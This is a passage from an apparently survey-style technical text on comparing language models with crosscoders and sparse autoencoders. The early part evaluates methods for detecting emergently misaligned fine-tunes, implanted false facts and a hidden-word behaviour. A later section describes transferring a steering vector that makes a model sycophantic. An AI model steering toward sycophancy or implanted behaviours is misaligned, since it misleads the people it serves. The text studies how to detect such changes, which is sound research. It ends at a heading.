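Steering sometimes produced the new behavior even in the base model. The base model normally denied, correctly, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it agreed when steered with the latent for false baking facts. Two latents from the emergently misaligned models, one controlling harmful advice and the other refusals, also affected the base model. A latent with a high relative decoder norm can therefore mark a direction that the base model can use but normally doesn't.

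The evidence was weakest for the cat-loving model. Steering with the latent had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. The latent did respond to cats and to number sequences like those in the training data, and the paper counts it as a success.

To compare Delta-Crosscoder with ADL, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 two steered responses and five texts that strongly activated the latent, then graded its guess about the fine-tuning on the same scale from 1 to 5. The two methods scored comparably on emergent misalignment and false facts, and perfectly on the hidden word. ADL scored higher on the cat-loving model. Unlike ADL's agent, the grader for Delta-Crosscoder could not question the models. The researchers also used ADL's best published result for each task.

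Delta-Crosscoder had a different advantage, because its training text included the fine-tuning data by default, while ADL uses only unrelated text. The five texts may therefore have come directly from the fine-tuning data. Retraining without that data, for emergent misalignment and one false fact, produced latents with similar effects. But the training text still included the generated answers, which could reveal the behavior.

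The paper's claim of no false positives needs a similar qualification. The paper counts a false positive when a method finds no relevant latent in a fine-tuned model, but that is a missed detection. Usually only the first of the top three latents affected the behavior, so the other two were often false leads. Three candidates are easy enough to test by hand, though.

A separate test used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would be to fine-tune the second copy briefly on ordinary text and check whether any latent then appeared to mark a new behavior.

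Delta-Crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as the standard crosscoders did, but the share of permanently inactive latents varied widely. In the cat-loving model, 64 percent of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were inactive, compared with 8 percent for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents.

### Choosing a method for the change one expects

No study has tested all these methods on the same models, but their designs indicate which changes each should be able to find:

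| Method | New direction | Old feature in new contexts | Constant shift on all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Yes, if it is frequent enough | Sometimes, as exclusive latents | No, the decoder bias absorbs it |
| Stage-wise diffing | Yes, if a latent turns toward it | Rarely, since the direction stays the same | No, the bias absorbs it |
| Base model's SAE on both models | No | Yes | Only along existing latents |
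| Diff-SAE | Yes | Yes, but it looks like a new direction | In the bias |
| ADL | Only if it affects the average | Only if it affects the average | Yes |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Yes | Sometimes, as non-shared latents | Possibly, as a dense latent |

The methods work best together. For example, a diff-SAE could find the tokens where something changed, and the base model's SAE could then show whether the base model already uses a similar direction elsewhere. But none of them can find a triggered behavior if the text doesn't contain the trigger.

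They also compare only activations, so they don't explain how the new weights produce the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a method that models this more directly. It trains a correction to the base model's MLP blocks so that they behave like those of the fine-tuned model, and the result describes a change in computation. The survey also notes a concern that applies to all the dictionary methods, that a sparse description may not be faithful to what the model does.

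## Following features through pre-training and reasoning training

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, but not when. To follow the change, researchers can train one crosscoder on many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each latent gets an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every checkpoint, and the crosscoder otherwise works as it does for two models. Lindsey and colleagues earlier used the same extension to cover three sizes of model.

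A latent has only one activation per token across all checkpoints, so changes in a feature during training appear in the latent's decoder vectors, one for each checkpoint. If the length of these vectors rises from near zero, researchers conclude that the feature has appeared. They interpret further growth as the feature getting stronger and a decline as the feature fading. Checkpoints from one training run share the same axes, so researchers can also measure how far the feature's direction rotates.

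### When features appear in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They chose 32 of each model's 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the last step, 143,000. Twenty of these come from before step 10,000, to give the most detail early in training. The crosscoders covered a middle layer, with up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger one.

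Most latents fell into two groups. One group was present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The other began to form around step 1,000. The model's loss fell quickly before then, but Ge and colleagues found that the model was mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

Most latents in the second group lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum. The spacing between Pythia's checkpoints doubles up to step 512, after which they come every 1,000 steps, so only 21 of the 32 are from step 1,000 or later. A latent that appears at step 1,000 and lasts for 20 checkpoints is still present near the end of training.

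More complex features tended to appear later. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the complexity of 100 random latents from Pythia-160M. The ratings correlated with when each latent peaked, but only at 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

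A typical latent's decoder vector also changed direction. Its vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and the direction changed only gradually from then on. Each latent started crosscoder training with identical decoder vectors for all 32 checkpoints, so the difference must have arisen during that training. But before a feature appears, its decoder vector is very short and its direction means little, so the sharp turn may partly reflect the absence of the features before step 1,000.

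### Can the penalty delay a feature's appearance?

Complete Shrinkage can make a feature seem to appear later than it did. Suppose a feature's strength grows steadily from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 11,000. With an L1 penalty and $\lambda = 0.4$, the decoder vector stays at zero until the strength passes 0.2, which happens at step 3,000. The feature then seems to appear 2,000 steps late.

Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, based on the tanh function. It acts much like L1 on weak contributions but levels off for strong ones, so it distorts the strength of well-developed features less than L1 does. It can still keep the decoder vector of a newly forming feature near zero. Their crosscoder also has a threshold that removes weak contributions at individual checkpoints.

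As a check, they trained linear classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a given latent was active. A classifier should succeed if the feature is already strong, even if its decoder vector is still near zero. Classifier error and decoder length had an average correlation of −0.87, so the lengths broadly track what the checkpoints contain. This is good evidence against large errors, but the correlation would barely weaken if decoder vectors grew a few checkpoints late. The test also used the smallest dictionary, with 6,144 latents.

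A crosscoder can also divide one continuing feature among several latents, much as Latent Decoupling divides a feature between two models. Ge and colleagues found three latents that responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Each appeared and vanished abruptly, which resembles separate features forming and disappearing, but at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one latent represented this concept. Ge and colleagues call such cases rare and find them mostly among dense latents, though the number of pieces grew with the size of the dictionary. Before concluding that a feature has disappeared, one should therefore check whether another latent with a similar direction took over.

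### When a latent starts to matter for a task

A feature can be present without affecting what the model writes. Ge and colleagues estimated each latent's effect on a task by multiplying its activation by the average gradient of the task score at several points between the latent being off and fully on. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The teachers near the desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared before latents for the end of the intervening phrase.

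They then removed either the highest-ranked latents or all the others. A few dozen latents were usually enough to disrupt or restore performance on simple grammar and copying tasks. The exception was a task that requires completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", where removing the top latents hurt performance but keeping only those latents did not restore it.

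Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, turned this kind of effect into a measure of when a latent becomes important. They trained L1 crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}^c$, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb weakens when the latent is set to zero. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

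$$ \mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}. $$

These are four latents from Pythia, with the shares at three points in training:

| Latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
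| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early latents tended to detect particular word pieces, while later ones tended to detect grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 percent at 4 billion. This fits the timing that Ge and colleagues found, since Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, which puts step 1,000 at about 2 billion tokens. New latents continued to become important after accuracy leveled off. In BLOOM, separate latents for individual languages gave way to latents shared across languages, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents than the languages in Latin script did.

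Unlike relative decoder norm, RelIE can detect when later layers begin to use a direction that has stayed the same. When Bayazit and colleagues removed latents one at a time, the relative size of the damage at two checkpoints had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE and about 0.8 with relative decoder norm. RelIE has an advantage in this test because it estimates the same damage.

It is still subject to Complete Shrinkage. A latent affects a checkpoint only through its decoder vector for that checkpoint, so if the L1 penalty sets that vector to zero, the indirect effect is also zero. Bayazit and colleagues also set estimated effects below 0.1 to zero, so a latent with a share of 0.00 may still have a weak effect. The "man" latent seems to vanish at 4 billion tokens and then return, possibly because another latent briefly took over.

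### Latents for "wait" in reasoning models

Pre-training starts from random weights, so it has to create most of a model's features. It is less clear what later training adds. A popular test case is reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek made several by distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on text from its large reasoning model R1.

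*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) trained L1 crosscoders with 32,768 latents on Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their distilled versions. Some of the latents most specific to the distilled models were for self-correction, often around the word "wait", and others were for checking a calculation. Adding one latent's decoder vector could make a distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" over and over. Another latent made it reach a conclusion with much less checking.

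Some latents most specific to the base model also responded to reasoning text. This could be a case of Latent Decoupling, but Baek and Tegmark thought the base model's latents only represented the token "wait". Steering didn't make the base model correct itself, and removing reasoning latents lowered the scores of words such as "wait" in the distilled model but hardly changed them in the base model. The removal test is weaker than it seems. Baek and Tegmark chose latents with longer decoder vectors in the distilled model, so setting one to zero removes less from the base model.

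The failed steering doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature either. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), which doesn't use crosscoders, derived steering vectors from a base model's activations. These vectors made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as vectors derived from the reasoning model, and the two kinds of vector were mostly parallel. Neither kind made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had the direction, and reasoning training seems to have changed how the model uses it.

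Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for latents that influence "wait" before the model writes it. They trained an L1 crosscoder on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its distilled reasoning version, then used gradients to find the 50 latents that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. The latents that lowered it were more often exclusive to the reasoning model than those that raised it. Troitskii and colleagues caution against relying on labels that mark latents as exclusive to one model, citing the artifacts that Minder and colleagues found.

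Their steering results don't depend on the labels. On a problem about prime numbers, steering with some latents made the reasoning model return to an earlier approach, express uncertainty or wrap up. Many latents that promoted "wait" just made it repeat the word. The researchers steered very strongly, adding vectors 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the activation itself, and they tested the full set of latents on only this problem. They also steered with four latents on 100 math problems. The unsteered model solved 81 percent of them. With three of the latents, accuracy was between 79 and 84 percent, which is within sampling error. With the fourth, which promoted "wait", accuracy fell to 61 percent.

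### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can teach reasoning by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written solutions, or by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for correct final answers. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models both ways on the same data and compared the resulting models using L1 crosscoders. SFT produced many latents with a relative decoder norm above 0.8, while RL produced few.

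The penalty was the same in both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. SFT probably changed the activations more, but because of Complete Shrinkage, the count doesn't show how many features were new. Even the few RL latents are doubtful, since nearly all the exclusive latents were false in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder for Nemotron, another RL-trained model.

Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder at each of five stages of training. The 50 latents most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same across stages, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing. They conclude that RL continually reorganizes the model's features. However, if RL produces few strongly specific latents, many of the top 50 will have nearly equal norms, and small differences between crosscoders could reorder them.

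To find out why RL on math also improved answers to general questions, researchers selected general questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They then looked for latents that were more active in the RL model on these questions, across five sets of general questions. This left 50 latents for one model and 16 for another. Setting these latents to zero made the RL models miss 14 to 46 percent of the selected questions. Amplifying them made the base models answer 13 to 56 percent of the selected questions correctly.

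The choice of questions inflates both effects. The RL model starts at 100 percent on them and the base model at zero, so any disruption can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Random guessing on four-option questions would bring the base model to 25 percent, and four of the ten reported gains are below that. The same intervention with randomly chosen latents would be a fairer baseline.

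### Measuring how each model uses a shared latent

Shi and colleagues also measured the difference in activation in a way that can make a feature look very different between models that use it identically. They ran each model's activations through its own half of the crosscoder's encoder. Suppose both models have a feature with strength 1. A crosscoder can compute the correct activation of 1 with encoder weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but also with 0.9 and 0.1. With the second pair, the separate halves give 0.9 and 0.1.

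*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) shows that this matters when two models are similar, because training then determines the sum of the encoder weights but leaves their difference near its random starting value. The paper's solution, the swap readout, puts the same model's activation into both inputs. In the example, the readout gives 1 for each model, and it would give 0.8 if training weakened the feature to 0.8.

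One study used BatchTopK crosscoders to examine on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model scores every token. Each crosscoder compared the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. In three experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no latent belonged mainly to the trained student. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 latents of their own, which the student did not acquire. For at least 98 percent of the student's frequently used latents, activation frequency changed by less than 20 percent.

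The largest changes were in the experiment where training altered the student most, and many involved words that mark a turn in the reasoning. A latent for "wait" was active 35 percent less often after training, nearly the same as the teacher's 34 percent. Latents for "maybe" and "perhaps" became more active, as in the teacher.

Yu and colleagues also studied a preliminary round of SFT on the teacher's solutions, which makes the later distillation work better. This round produced no exclusive latents either, but it changed the activations of shared ones. When the researchers added those changes to a student that had skipped the preliminary SFT, its accuracy on competition math rose from 18.6 to 21.3 percent, close to the 21.9 percent of a student that had received it. Assigning the same changes to the wrong latents didn't help. These results are evidence that the changes in shared latents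 matter. However, computing the changes for each token requires running the model that had the preliminary SFT on the same text, so the added vector may also contain information about that model's progress on the problem.

### New features or new uses of old ones?

The studies of later training disagree largely by sparsity rule. Those that used L1 crosscoders found latents specific to the trained model, while Yu and colleagues, who used BatchTopK crosscoders, found none. Yu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Shi and colleagues over SFT to the training data, since their student imitated its own teacher while the other models imitated solutions from a separate, stronger model. That may be right, but the two studies also used different sparsity rules. Training both kinds of crosscoder on the same SFT model would separate the two explanations.

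BatchTopK can also miss small changes, and Yu and colleagues report that the student's activations changed by only 7 to 12 percent of their length. Their result rules out a large set of strong new features, but the student could still have gained a few weak or rare ones.

A crosscoder's design can also fix in advance which latents are exclusive to one model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studied a model trained by RL to use tools, with a partitioned crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model. Steering with one of these latents can show that it influences tool use. But because the design makes the latent exclusive, its exclusivity isn't evidence about whether the base model had the feature.

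The evidence so far suggests that reasoning training reuses features the base model already has, mainly because steering vectors from a base model also work in its reasoning version. To show that training created a feature, a study would need to find a direction that stays specific to the trained model under BatchTopK and Latent Scaling, and that researchers can't recover from the base model's activations.

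## Shared dictionaries for models of different families

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same number of layers, the same width and almost always the same tokenizer, so a researcher can record both models' activations at, say, layer 13 on the same token and compare them directly. Models that don't descend from one another may differ in all three.

Differences in activation width cause the least trouble, because a crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder vectors for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model from DeepSeek, whose activation vectors have 2,880 and 4,096 entries respectively. But even when the widths match, the two models' axes are unrelated, so a shared latent can't be checked by comparing the directions of its two decoder vectors.

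Choosing which layers to compare is harder. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle of each model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer of the smaller model and picked the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA similarity to it. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this paired layers a little over three quarters of the way through each model. For Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, it paired the halfway point of the first with a point a third of the way through the second, so the best match isn't always at the same relative depth. A poor choice can create false differences. For example, if one model represents "left" as a verb by its chosen layer and the other does so only two layers after its own, a latent for the verb may look exclusive to the first.

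### Pairing tokens by the text they cover

A crosscoder needs both models' activations for the same piece of text, and different tokenizers make it hard to say which activations those are. Suppose two models split "In 1989 the wall fell" like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | In | 1989 | the | wall | fell | |
| Model B | In | 198 | 9 | the | wall | fell |

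If we pair tokens by position, A's "the" goes with B's "9", A's "wall" with B's "the", and every later pair is off by one. A latent for walls would then have to activate on different rows of the data for each model, which a crosscoder can't represent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair tokens by their text instead. Their algorithm moves through both sequences together and compares the next token of each. If both tokens are "In", it pairs them. If model A has "1989" where model B has "198" followed by "9", the algorithm extends the side with the shorter text, here model B's, so that the two sides match. It then keeps one activation from each model, taken at the last token of the matching stretch. In model B this is the activation on "9", which can contain information about the whole year because the model can attend to the earlier token.

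The procedure aligned over 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models tested. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with emoji or curly quotation marks that the tokenizers split differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to four language models at once. In 93 percent of its matches, every model used a single token, and the matched positions covered 91 to 93 percent of each model's tokens.

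However, the missing tokens aren't a random sample, because both versions skip the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A comparison across families would therefore miss many latents like the template-token ones in Gemma. Split words can also produce false differences, since B's activation on "9" represents a lone digit as well as a year, while A's activation on "1989" doesn't represent a lone digit.

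### Encoding from one model and decoding into all

A crosscoder adds up contributions from all its models to compute a latent's activation. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a shared dictionary that encodes from only one model at a time. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and a training step works as follows:

1. Pick one model, $i$, at random and run its encoder on a batch of its activations. The TopK rule keeps the strongest latents.
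2. Feed these latent activations to every model's decoder, which gives a reconstruction $\hat{x}^{\,i\to j}$ for each model $j$.
3. Add up the errors, $\sum_j \lVert x^j - \hat{x}^{\,i\to j}\rVert$, and use the total to update the encoder and decoder of model $i$.

In the published procedure, a model's decoder changes only on training steps that use that model's encoder. Agreement between the models therefore has to come from the encoders, each of which must learn to produce activations that the other models' decoders can use.

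Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the last layers of three vision models. DINOv2 learned from images alone, partly by matching different views of the same image. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and ViT learned to classify images using labels. All three split an image into a grid of patches, which serve as tokens.

To see how evenly the models use a latent, the researchers calculated its firing entropy,

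$$ H_k = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_k^i \log p_k^i , $$

where $p_k^i$ is the share of latent $k$'s firings that come from model $i$. It is 1 if all three models use the latent equally often and 0 if only one uses it. More than 1,000 latents were at or near 1. A second group had values around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that we would get if two models used a latent equally and the third never did.

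A latent that fires on 100 patches in each model, but never on the same patch, still has an entropy of 1, so high entropy alone doesn't mean that the models agree. The researchers therefore measured the share of a latent's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both others. This share was above 0.5 for the 100 or so latents that contribute most to the reconstruction, but it averaged 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. Most firings therefore had no counterpart in at least one other model.

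The latents that fired together included ones for yellow, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, and the faces of animals in a group. Some latents fired only for DINOv2, such as ones for lines converging toward a vanishing point and for the top face of a box, which is plausible for a model that learned from different views of the same scene. The researchers also generated, for each model, an image that activates a given latent as strongly as possible. For a latent labeled "brown grass", the images for some models contained birds, so a shared latent can differ between models in ways that its label doesn't describe.

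Two other results from Thasarathan and colleagues are weaker than they first appear. The latents that fired together most often also contributed most to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 joint firings. But both quantities rise with how often a latent is active. Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the shared dictionary with ordinary SAEs for each model. Only 23 to 38 percent of latents had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, which they suggest is because joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But Paulo and Belrose found, with a stricter test, that SAEs that differ only in random seed can also leave more than half their latents unmatched. Without a retrained baseline, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

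### What prediction tests that joint encoding does not

Suppose model B has a feature for sarcasm and model A has nothing like it. A crosscoder can read sarcasm from B's activations, so it may reconstruct both models very well. A Universal SAE that encodes from A reconstructs B less well, because nothing in A's activations indicates whether the text is sarcastic. If it does predict B well from A, that is evidence that A contains much of the same information, in a form that a simple encoder can extract. Thasarathan and colleagues found that every model's latents predicted the other models' activations better than guessing the average activation would, but the average is a weak baseline.

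Prediction still doesn't show that a latent stands for the same feature in both models. In the earlier example of satire and politics, A's satire latent would predict B's politics feature quite well. Encoding from one model prevents information from leaking in from the other, but it can't separate concepts that usually appear together in the text.

Like a crosscoder's training loss, the loss that Thasarathan and colleagues use favors latents that are useful to every model, as they acknowledge. We therefore can't use the number of universal latents to determine what proportion of the models' features is universal.

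### Stitching two models with a linear map

One can also translate activations without a shared dictionary. Model stitching learns a map from one model's residual stream to another's, so the first model can process the early layers and the second can finish the computation. Chen and colleagues used affine maps, which consist of a matrix and a constant vector. For a smaller model A and a larger model B,

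$$ h_B \approx h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_A \approx h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}. $$

They trained both maps together to minimize the squared error in each direction, with a penalty if translating a vector up and back down, or down and back up, didn't return the original. All their model pairs came from a single family and shared a tokenizer, so the experiments test differences in size but not in family.

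These are the losses for predicting the next token, where lower is better. "Small to large" means that the smaller model ran the early layers and the larger one finished:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

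Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as performing close to the originals, which is fair for GPT-2 but less so for Gemma. The small-to-large GPT-2 hybrid predicts text as well as GPT-2 Small. The equivalent Gemma hybrid has a loss 0.76 higher than the smaller model's, so it gives the correct token about half the probability on (geometric) average. Translating the small model's activations into the larger model's space and back added less than 1 percent to its loss in all three pairs. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, because a wider space can hold a full copy of a narrower one and the training penalty encourages such a copy.

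The two maps let us move an entire SAE from A to B. We translate B's activations down, run A's SAE, and translate its reconstruction up. Because the maps are affine, these steps combine into a new SAE for B in which each decoder vector $d_i$ becomes $d_i P_{\uparrow}$. The transferred SAEs did better than random ones but worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. For Gemma, the share of unexplained variance doubled from 21 to 42 percent. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred decoder vectors cannot span more dimensions than the smaller model has.

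A transferred SAE is still a good starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than an SAE with random starting weights. This figure includes the computation for the stitch, but it applies only if the smaller model's SAE already exists and the activations are on disk. For small dictionaries, the stitch took more computation than it saved.

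The shortcut would be a poor basis for comparing models. The copied latents moved less during training than randomly initialized ones, so the larger model's dictionary may resemble the smaller one's partly because it began as a copy. Gemma Scope's shared random seed raised the same concern for matching studies.

### Which features survive the translation

Chen and colleagues also moved individual directions between models. They tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a few SAE latents to detect a property of the text. A probe retrained on the transferred latents was nearly as accurate as one using the larger model's own SAE. Without retraining, it still beat a random-latent baseline on most of eight datasets. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. Those that make one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked almost as well in the other model for some languages,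 generally the more common ones, and hardly at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

To find out which latents transfer, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic otherwise. They then compared each latent's estimated contribution to the next token before and after transfer from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer very well or badly.

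Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. The sorting method could also explain some of the spread, because "semantic" covers every latent that was inactive on at least one version and so may include very different kinds of latent.

Some latents kept an identifiable function after transfer. One in GPT-2 Small effectively switches off an attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text. In GPT-2 Medium, it had the same effect on a head, but it also had the opposite effect, which the researchers couldn't explain.

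Later work extends these tests to models of different families. Ognev and colleagues fitted linear maps between four families, and the maps explained 61 percent of the target model's variance on average. Jiralerspong and Bricken use such a map to score how exclusive a latent is to one model. They also used a crosscoder to translate steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the method had not just found an existing sycophancy latent. This is encouraging evidence that the shared latents represent similar features in both models, although it rests on comparing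 sample replies.

### One dictionary for four language families

SharedSAE is an attempt to replace separate SAEs for language models with a common one. Ognev and colleagues trained it on activations from base models of four families (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B), taken from the residual stream about 85 percent of the way through each model. The training data covered 3.9 million aligned positions from English educational web pages. The SAE has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time.

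As in a Universal SAE, every model has its own encoder and decoder. The main difference is that the models usually choose the active latents together. Let $a^m$ be the list of latent activations that model $m$'s encoder computes before any selection. The dictionary keeps the latents with the highest totals in

$$ \sum_{m} \frac{a^m}{\lVert a^m\rVert}, $$

and each model then uses its own activations for those latents. Dividing by the length gives every model an equal say. This is necessary because typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 1,000 across the four models. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93 percent of the vote in an early experiment.

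In half the training steps, one randomly chosen model alone selects the latents, so the dictionary can later be used when only one model is running. The loss includes each model's errors in reconstructing itself and every other model, after a correction for scale.

The cost of sharing is small. The fractions of variance explained, with each model choosing its own latents, are:

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
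|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model SAE | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 |

On average, SharedSAE reached 96.6 percent of the single-model score. When spliced into the models, its reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities somewhat more than those of the single-model SAEs did, with an average KL divergence of 0.330 against 0.274. Ognev and colleagues reimplemented the Universal SAE themselves for language models. They also trained a crosscoder, which averaged only 0.574. Its score of 0.233 on Gemma suggests that it handled the differences in scale badly, so the result is weak evidence about crosscoders in general.

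The headline score for predicting one model from another is 0.749, but joint encoding weakens this result. Activations from all four models, including the target model, determine which latents are used, and the scale correction uses the length of the target's own latent activations. In a stricter test, only the source model's activations determined the latents, and the scale was fixed in advance. The reconstructions recovered 92 to 96 percent of the target model's loss, on a scale where the average activation scores 0, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the target's own latents. The KL divergence roughly doubled. Even so, one model's latents carry most of what another model from a different family needs at that layer to predict the next token.

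### Does a latent mean the same thing in every model?

Ognev and colleagues first checked whether the models choose the same latents independently. On an average token, all four models chose 59 of their 128 latents in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Across pairs of models, a latent's activations had a median correlation of 0.785. When the researchers instead matched separately trained SAEs by correlation, the median was 0.43 between models and 0.77 between two SAEs for the same Qwen model.

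These figures don't measure natural similarity, because training pushes the encoders to agree. In an early experiment without the training term for reconstructing other models, each model's reconstruction of itself was about as good as with it, and the median correlation fell only from 0.87 to 0.70. But the variance that one model's latents explained in another fell from 60 percent to 4 percent. So latents can be active together and still be nearly useless for translating between models.

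The best answer to this objection comes from models that the researchers added later. For each one, they froze the existing dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder. In each of four trials, they trained the dictionary on three of the four original models and then added the fourth. The added models reached 98 percent of the single-model score on average, and their latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as in joint training. Since the added model couldn't influence what the latents represented, the agreement must reflect content it shares with the others. The method also worked for a chat-tuned Llama and for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers.

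Descriptions of the latents also transfer between models, at least for latents that have a clear description. For 90 latents, the researchers generated a separate description from each model's own top examples, and in 88 cases all four descriptions named the same concept. But they had picked candidates partly for high correlation between models, and descriptions will naturally agree if a latent's top examples are largely the same sentences in every model. In a broader sample of 100 latents, only 11 percent of pairings between a shared description and a model met the standard for clarity. Single-model SAEs did no better, so the low figure reflects a general problem with describing latents.

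A further test on Wikipedia text, which was not in the dictionary's training data, found a median correlation of 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from the models and not from the shared training text. The result shows that the dictionary works outside its training corpus. However, all the models received the same Wikipedia sentences, and some latents may track little more than the current word. Attaching a network with random weights, similar to Lan and colleagues' control, would show how much agreement the text alone can produce.

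SharedSAE is less suitable for finding differences. When the researchers classified latents on a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 seemed to belong to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did. After further checks on the most suspicious cases, the researchers found 24 latents that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The loss rewards latents that work for all four models, so this low count does not show that the models have almost no features of their own. Features found in only one model may be in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary does not explain.

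### Other ways to reuse a dictionary

Ognev and colleagues consider SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, 2026) the closest of several related methods that appeared at about the same time. SPARC also selects latents using votes from all the models, but it doesn't balance those votes. In Ognev and colleagues' tests, it explained 73 percent of the variance when all four models voted and 61 percent when each ran alone. The drop was mainly due to Gemma, on which SPARC nearly failed.

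Other methods keep a labeled dictionary and connect new models to it. Atlas-Alignment (2025) translates the new model's activations into the space of a model that already has labels. A 2026 proposal by Wu and Che fits only a new decoder. Ognev and colleagues tested both approaches on a Gemma model that their dictionary had not included. The two approaches reached 69 and 80 percent of the single-model score, compared with 98 percent for a new encoder and decoder. Ognev and colleagues used their own versions of the competing methods, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

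### The same content, but perhaps not the same computation

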